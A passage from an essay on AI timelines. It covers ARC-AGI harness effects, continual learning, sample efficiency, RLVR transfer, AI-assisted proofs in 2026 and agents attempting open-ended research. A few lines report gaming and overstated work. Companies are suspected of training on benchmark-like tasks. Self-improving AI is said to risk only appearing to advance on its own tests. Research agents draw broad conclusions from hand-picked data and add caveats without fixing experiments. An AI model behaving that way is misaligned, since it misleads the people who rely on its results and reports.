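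ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model's three results. GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it under two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each game state to a model and controls what the model can remember. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and kept only the notes Astra wrote. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and summarised old material when the record grew too long.

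The harness made a very large difference. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness, as TNW notes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still steep.

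It matters whether the better harness supplies help that a general intelligence should not need. OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thinks general-purpose settings open to every user are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. By that standard the 99.9% is a legitimate score, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games under the Standard harness.

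### Whether coverage explains the scores

A system can do well on an ARC test without much general ability. Cognizant trained a very small model from scratch on ARC data, and within about four hours on a single chip it solved roughly 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. It solved about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Skill that comes from training on similar problems should drop like this when the problems change. Claude Opus 5 scored only seven points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, but its developers had had more than a year to prepare for the newer version. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. If so, the early failures and the recent successes are equally weak evidence about general intelligence.

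Developers may also have trained for ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, and found that it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

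Targeted training would produce this pattern, but one odd game is weak evidence for it. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC games while trailing far behind overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones. Developers probably trained for this kind of game, and some of the improvement probably carried over to others.

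GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to explain by training coverage alone. Training on thousands of similar games could teach a model how to explore, but Astra still had to work out the rules of private games it had never seen. It tracked objects and rules in its own compact notation, which it used to plan its moves. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more action-efficient even after models could solve the games.

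Counting actions, however, leaves out part of Chollet's definition. The denominator of his ratio includes all earlier experience, and Astra's training gave it far more of that than any person gets in a lifetime. Astra may therefore still be a much less efficient learner than a human while being quicker to work out a new game. That matters for a theory of intelligence, but an employer who needs a new task done next week cares more about how quickly the model can learn it. Whether the model retains what it learns is a separate question about continual learning.

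### From a failure to a date

A failure shows what a model cannot do reliably when it is tested. The three ARC tests show how long developers then took to overcome such failures. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 took five years to pass 85%. On ARC-AGI-2, models passed 90% within 16 months. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra reached 99.9% in a little over five months, though it has not passed 90% under the Standard harness. In July 2026, when the ARC-AGI-3 record was 7.8%, the blogger Alberto extrapolated the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year.

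Critics answer that developers fix the failures a test exposes but not the underlying weakness, so the next test exposes it again. Results on the ARC-AGI benchmarks give them some support. After o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the best reasoning models still scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. Once models had mastered the first version and were improving on the second, they scored below 1% on the third. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because people systematically recombine the parts of a thought. Neural networks can learn to do this, but their design doesn't guarantee it, so researchers have to keep adding corrections.

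The theory does not settle how well the corrections will work, and an ability can be dependable without following from a system's design. The same work cites neural models' persistent difficulty with ARC tasks, but four months after the work appeared, Opus 5 had scored above 90% on both sets of ARC grid puzzles.

Low opening scores are also not independent evidence that the weakness persists. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models cannot, so each new version starts near zero almost by construction. The shrinking intervals are open to a similar objection, since companies now spend far more on training and pay more attention to these tests. A better sign of general progress would be designers finding it harder to invent tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. Chollet proposed this test in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody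 can create such tasks.

AI has made progress by that standard, but the progress is incomplete. Before scores rose, Chollet said that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize stood by this after Astra's result, but said that Astra is not AGI because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself, which most people would also find hard. If future tests have to be that demanding, the original argument will have lost much of its evidence, because it relied on AI failing at simple things.

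Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, released in November 2025, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example is a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by restoring the first. He compares models to a student who masters competitive programming through 10,000 hours of practice, and says that another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. He suspects that companies choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which would help explain why models score so well on them but disappoint in use.

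Sutskever concludes that humans have a better method of learning than models do, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would give models an equivalent. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start comparable to a great deal of training data in vision and movement, which helps explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

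Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is evidence against a sweeping version of Sutskever's claim, but it does not show that models learn from training as efficiently as people do. Sutskever's own forecast also shows that his diagnosis does little to narrow the range of possible dates. Like Ord, he takes human learning as proof that a better method is possible. He says he has ideas about how to achieve it, and he forecast a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045.

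## Learning on the job and unwritten knowledge

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience on the job, after training. People improve this way throughout their careers. When GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of a new game, however, the model itself does not change, so it starts the next session without what it learned unless some software has saved notes. Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI cannot replace most office workers until models can learn continually.

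He made the case in June, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and extended it in December. The argument has three premises:

1. Most jobs depend on skills and knowledge that workers pick up from feedback in one particular workplace.
2. Models do not keep what they learn while working.
3. Developers cannot make up for this by training the skills in beforehand, because there are too many of them and they differ between workplaces.

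If so, AI will do many tasks but few whole jobs until someone solves continual learning, which Patel expected to take years. He changed his view in November 2026, but whether the premises are true depends on other evidence.

### The editor and the biologist

Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his business to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write. He rated the results five out of ten. His human editors got better at some of these tasks by noticing what he and the audience liked, but a model improved only within a session. Its first suggestions for an essay were bad, and it began to make good ones after he had rewritten several paragraphs. The next day its suggestions were bad again. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

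His December essay, which Grilo reposted, adds an example from a dinner. A biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel objects to the amount of work involved. The model would have to suit the way this one laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist's next small task would need another training project, whereas a new colleague would learn both from a few corrections.

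Patel also argues that the money AI companies now pay to train models in web browsers and Excel is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. This argument is weakened because a company that expects continual learning in three years can still make money from Excel skills in the meantime. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once in the tools everyone uses. His argument depends on the narrower claim that a large part of most jobs is specific to each workplace.

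### Weights, context and notes

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that store everything it learns from its training data. Developers freeze the weights before release, so a user's correction does not change them.

The context window is the text a model can work with at one time, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Models learn quickly from it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a reply to arguments like Patel's, points out that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example. By January 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But the window is cleared when the session ends.

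Software can also save notes in files or a database and copy the relevant ones back into the context later, but notes keep only what someone put into words and thought worth saving. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it would then undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the reason could go into a comment in the code, where human programmers put such things. That should work for reasons and facts, but it is less clear what note would convey an editor's sense of which clip is funny.

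Context also takes far more memory per token than weights do. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *More open questions*, Patel compares the two for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each token in its context takes 320 kilobytes. Dividing the size of the weights by the number of training tokens gives 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less, so the weights keep very little of any one document. Patel thinks that this kind of compression helps people generalise, and that a model with an ever-growing context would not get this benefit.

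### Why models do not update their weights at work

The obvious solution is to let the weights change during use, but training a network on a new task can wipe out earlier skills because the same weights store both. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and *Transformer* reports that it still affects large language models. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones. They can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA works well for small changes, but according to *Transformer*, it can't teach a model something very different from what it already knows.

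Cost is another obstacle, because developers serve the same weights to millions of users, and a version for each workplace would need its own data, training and checks. Storing each version would be easy, since the changes can be saved as a LoRA adapter about the size of a short phone video. Training is harder, because reinforcement learning usually has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while in an office it may get one attempt and a vague comment from the manager.

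Then someone has to make sure that the updated model is still safe and works. Developers test a particular set of weights before release. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that those test results might no longer hold for a model that kept learning. Malicious users could also teach such a model bad behaviour.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's June essay, doubts that any of this requires a new kind of learning. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He adds that models usually fail at long programming tasks because they get confused or plan poorly, and seldom because they can't learn on the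 job.

### How much less efficiently models learn

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. A model trained on 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens is trained on 50,000 to 500,000 times as much text.

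One reply is that the brain is bigger than current models, and bigger models need less data. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla formula, in which one term of the loss depends on model size and another on the amount of text. When a developer splits compute optimally between the two, the size term is about 0.82 times the text term (the ratio of the exponents, 0.28 to 0.34). An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the text term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The model would then need less text by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is a small part of the 50,000-fold gap. The formula may not hold so far outside the range in which researchers tested it, but on this evidence size alone does not explain the gap.

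*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to comparing how much data people and neural networks need to learn a task, because an adult already has decades of experience while a network often starts from nothing. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the disguised version. The post also describes EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict what its actions will do and practises on those predictions. After about two hours of play per game, its average score on a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, although it did badly on some long games with rare rewards.

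Steven Byrnes, a researcher who thinks that AI still lacks an important algorithm, replies that a gap remains even in a fair comparison. Nobody can give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The post he is answering also says that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. So the 50,000-fold figure exaggerates the difference, but Patel's argument requires only that a model learn much less than a new employee from the same week at work.

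### Knowledge outside the training data

Even an AI that learns efficiently needs something to learn from. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and much of what a good nurse or salesman knows is tacit in this way. Companies keep other knowledge in private emails and records, which a developer cannot collect from the web. Some knowledge does not exist yet, such as how customers will react to a product that no company has tried to sell.

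Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, centres an argument against a sudden jump to superintelligence on this. He says that models get good at what they practise, and that practice requires real problems and a reliable sign of success. For most work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because the code that programmers write is itself on the internet. Reed guesses that without the internet, training models to program as well as they do would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other occupations are in that position now.

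Reed argues that greater sample efficiency would not help where the relevant data does not exist. Simulation would not help either, because the simulator would have to contain the answers the model is supposed to find, such as what millions of buyers want. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at its own tests and might only appear to approach superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Reed concludes that AI will gain further ability through slow, expensive deployment in the real economy.

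Human learning is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. A new manager can become competent in months without recordings of her predecessor's decisions to practise on. An AI that learned as well as she does would need contact with the workplace, but perhaps not much. Reed replies that researchers could not develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, as evolution had. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts Reed's view with that of Tom Davidson of Forethought, who thinks that digital tasks would mostly be enough. If a method learns law, Pokémon and drug discovery quickly, a small sample of real work might confirm that it generalises.

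Reed's argument also supports a delay of years more than decades. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail. By that account, such delays would add several years to the take-off.

### What developers pay for practice

Developers already buy much of the practice material that the internet lacks. They pay experts for worked answers, and they buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are software where a model can attempt a task and receive a score. An environment might be a copy of an online shop in which the model has to order the right item.

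The market has grown large, although the figures come from scattered reports:

- Scale AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*.
- Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite in Epoch AI's newsletter.
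- Leading developers regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of business software such as Salesforce, according to the blogger andersonbcdefg, in *Don't build an RL environment startup*.

The compute for each task is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a typical attempt uses about 100,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50 at the price xAI charged for Grok 4. Five hundred attempts would cost $750. Mechanize expected compute spending to reach a few thousand dollars per task within a year, and argued that developers should therefore pay for better tasks. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

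Beren Millidge takes the spending as evidence that models lack the core learning ability that AGI requires. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, he likens the spending to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software as rules. Specialists now supply worked examples instead, and he reasons that models with that core ability would not need so many. He says this moved him *slightly* towards longer timelines.

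A commenter on the post gives substantial weight to the opposite hypothesis, without claiming to know which is right. On this view, companies have built a process that finds a valuable skill models lack, creates data for it and adds it to the next training run. Repeating that process enough times could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if no single model ever learned as efficiently as a person. Companies would pay for data under either hypothesis, so spending alone doesn't show which is right. A better test is whether each new skill takes fewer examples than the last, as it should if models are learning to learn, but developers do not publish those numbers.

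AI developers can probably afford to cover the skills that everyone in an occupation shares. At $1 billion each, covering 800 occupations would cost $800 billion, less than the industry was spending per year on AI chips and data centres by 2026. They may run out of experts before they run out of money. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists to hire, and that working too fast produces "slop". This budget also would not cover local knowledge, such as knowledge of one laboratory's slides, so Patel's third premise still holds for that kind of knowledge.

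### Long context and shared experience

Patel fairly states the main alternative in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). If new employees take six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep all six months in its context. Six months of full-time work comes to about two million words at 2,000 words an hour, the rate behind Patel's estimate for childhood. That might nearly fit in the largest context windows of early 2026, if a word counts as roughly one token. At Llama 3's memory use per token, it would occupy about 640 gigabytes for each AI worker, though newer designs use less memory. Screens and video would add a great deal.

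Even if six months fit into the window, the model may not use them well. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel that performance may fall when a model trained on short contexts has to handle long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks does not carry over to long ones, but it could also mean only that developers should train on longer contexts. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning was preserved, which is encouraging, though the games in that test are short compared with a job.

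Zvi adds that employers spend years training people but have barely tried to train AI. A doctor needs college, medical school and a residency before becoming profitable to employ, while Patel's hundred hours amount to two and a half weeks of full-time work. Zvi thinks that with curated examples, purpose-built tools and some fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), a model could learn most of Patel's preferences without anything resembling human learning. Patel has answered such proposals by repeating his comparison with music lessons. If each student plays the saxophone once and leaves notes for the next, nobody learns to play, and Patel does not think AI can do whole jobs from notes alone.

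The most promising reply, which Patel and Reed partly share, may be that deployed models encounter the private, local and unwritten knowledge that training lacks. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to inference, none of which currently improves the model. Millidge suggested to him that agents could work in many firms and periodically send what they had learned to a central model. Every copy would then benefit from the experience of all the others, which no human workforce can match. However, customers would have to agree to share their data, and Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn much more than the next thousand.

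### Systems that learned after release in 2026

Continual learning already works in narrow applications. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and Bosch could not keep all the earlier sensor data for retraining. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports a commercial feature that adapts industrial image recognition to changing production conditions. That task is close to the macrophage problem, which suggests that keeping one local classifier up to date need not be a large project, though doing so would not cover the biologist's many other tasks.

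Products for language models mostly automate retraining. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns workplace events into training data. It treats an employee's edit to a suggested reply as evidence of which wording was better, and a reopened support ticket as a failure. The service then fine-tunes the model and tests the update before release. The announcement gives no performance results and lists noisy signals and overfitting to recent events among the known dangers.

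Research on new designs is at an earlier stage. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, lets some parts of a network change quickly while others change slowly. A test model called HOPE beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not show it learning new skills in a real workplace. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik to combine learning from observation and learning from action under a single controller. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026, but none of these systems learns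 on the job nearly as well as Patel's editors do.

### How long the missing ability might take

Patel's own dates were not very late. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. That December he expected companies to release a partial version of continual learning in 2026 and thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also thought that agents one could treat like an employee or intern would take about a decade (Willison 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

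Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Patel in 2025 that they agreed about nearly everything except this date, which Kokotajlo put at the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research first, so that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would come several years sooner. Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability.

The argument implies a much later date if the first attempts fail. Patel expects growth in training compute to slow after 2030. Progress would then depend on new algorithms, and the chance of AGI in each later year would fall. In that case, he wrote, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

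## From checkable tasks to open-ended work

If models do not learn on the job, developers have to teach them skills beforehand. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), one of the main training methods, needs a program to check the answers. Models have improved fastest in mathematics and software, where programs can often do this. Most valuable work cannot be checked this way, or shows its results only after months. If skill at checkable tasks carries over only weakly to other work, AI will take longer to master most jobs than its scores in mathematics and programming suggest.

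### How RLVR works

Training repeats the same steps over a large set of problems:

1. The developer gives the model a problem that has a known answer or a set of tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, often 8 or 16, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. A program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right or the code passes every test, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the attempts that beat the group's average and less likely to produce the rest.

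GRPO, the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, calculates how strongly to reinforce each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model can therefore learn without being shown a solution, but it has to find one itself at least occasionally.

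### Which work a program can check

A check has to be practical to run thousands of times, give a result soon, and be hard to pass without doing the work. How well checks can meet these conditions varies greatly between kinds of work.

| Work | Usual check | Wait for a result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program verifies every step | Seconds to a day | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
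| Mathematics with a known answer | A program compares the final answer | Seconds | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Software | Automatic tests | Seconds to hours | Faults that no test covers |
| Research paper | Expert reviewers | Weeks to months | Errors that reviewers overlook |
| Management | Profits, staff turnover, customers' opinions | Months to years | How much the manager contributed |
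| Long-run strategy | The organisation's later success | Years | What another strategy would have achieved |

A single job usually spans several rows. A programmer's code can pass every test even though the company should never have built the product.

Experts' judgement is a much noisier signal than a test suite. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two trials in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. People can still recognise good research and good management, but the argument requires only that their judgement be too slow, costly or unreliable to score thousands of attempts.

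### New ability or better reliability

Some researchers ask whether RLVR teaches a model anything new, even in mathematics. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after this training. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude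 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model find good solutions more often but does not take it beyond what it learned in pretraining. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve, but this method requires that a stronger model already exist.

Reliability alone is very valuable, though. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so its pass@64 has little room to improve. Raising its single-attempt success rate from 5% to 90% would still make it far more useful, especially in work where nobody can easily pick out the good attempts.

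Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. When they counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model beat the original at every k up to 1,024. However, another language model graded the reasoning, with some manual checks. Yue and colleagues had also checked for guessing by reading solutions to the hardest school problems that the original model could answer. The original model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

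The clearest counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a programming language for an old puzzle game, so the four-billion-parameter model they used could not have seen solutions in it. The model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and ordinary RLVR failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model almost never succeeded. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved the whole test set.

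Other results depend on the task and the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training let models of two sizes solve logic puzzles that the original models could not, but only the larger one outperformed its original at every k on a mathematics exam. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that about a third of the mathematics methods it covered were reported to solve a wider range of problems. It also found that new abilities appear most reliably where a program can check the result and grade partial progress.

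Whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives models new abilities was still an open question in 2026. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In a separate experiment, however, much longer training modestly improved reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when they sometimes produce a correct answer and are rewarded for it. RLVR can therefore add ability, but not dependably. Most of this research used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, for which companies do not publish the same comparisons.

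### Transfer from mathematics and code

The argument for a long timeline depends more on whether the gains spread to other work. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. One small programming model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it. Hu and colleagues also trained copies of one model on mathematics, code or other subjects. Training on mathematics improved results in code, and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine.

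In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result by training a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. The model's score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and its average on four tests that require little reasoning rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. Its score on a set of medical questions rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%. When they instead trained the model to imitate another model's solutions to the same problems, its average on the four tests fell below 30%.

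The studies' different starting models may explain part of the difference. Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained. Such a model often contains the information needed for an answer but presents it badly. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions, so training had less room to improve how they presented answers. Over half of the gain in Huan's four-test average came from one test of conversational question answering, on which the original model had scored only 10%.

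Neither study tested open-ended work. Even their legal and medical benchmarks consist of questions that a program can mark. If gains spread unevenly among such questions, they may spread even less to running a project. Both studies date from 2025, and the leading companies train on a much wider range of tasks.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics shows how far models can go where checking is strict. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, by the count in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

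On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture central to the study of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A day later the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematical library, certified the statement and the proof as correct, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checking programs agreed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Institute has not awarded its prize for the problem, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

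The other results have had different degrees of scrutiny. OpenAI wrote its Navier–Stokes result in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). That rules out most faulty steps, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the intended one. OpenAI's own Lean version is therefore weaker evidence than the outside certification of the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Mathematicians have yet to read many other proofs. Before the Riemann proof was certified, Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* described thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs for mathematicians to go through.

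Training that only made old solutions more reliable seems unlikely to have produced these proofs, since nobody had found them before. But a long proof can combine many steps that the original model could have taken one at a time. Human direction also mattered. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work towards a promising combination of ideas and Claude far outpaced him near the end.

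People who expect transformative AI late and those who expect it early can both accept these results. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety quoted by thezvi, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". He includes AI research in that, but others disagree.

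### Two research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended work directly. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training examples.

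The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a 24-hour extension, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for GPU experiments, and web access. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but they didn't. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

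The logs showed five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They drew broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked data.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the experiments.
- They did not start again after an approach failed. One discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind could work.
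- They managed resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent.
- They lost track of instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

A second run on the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar failures. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little to test its best idea properly.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The human authors had spent months on their papers, and no human team attempted the questions in six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5.

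The Riemann proof differed from the agents' work in human guidance and time, as well as in checking. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for about six weeks and chose the direction himself, while the agents worked alone for six days. But choosing a direction was one of the things the agents did worst, and no program can check that choice in advance.

### Substitutes for an automatic check

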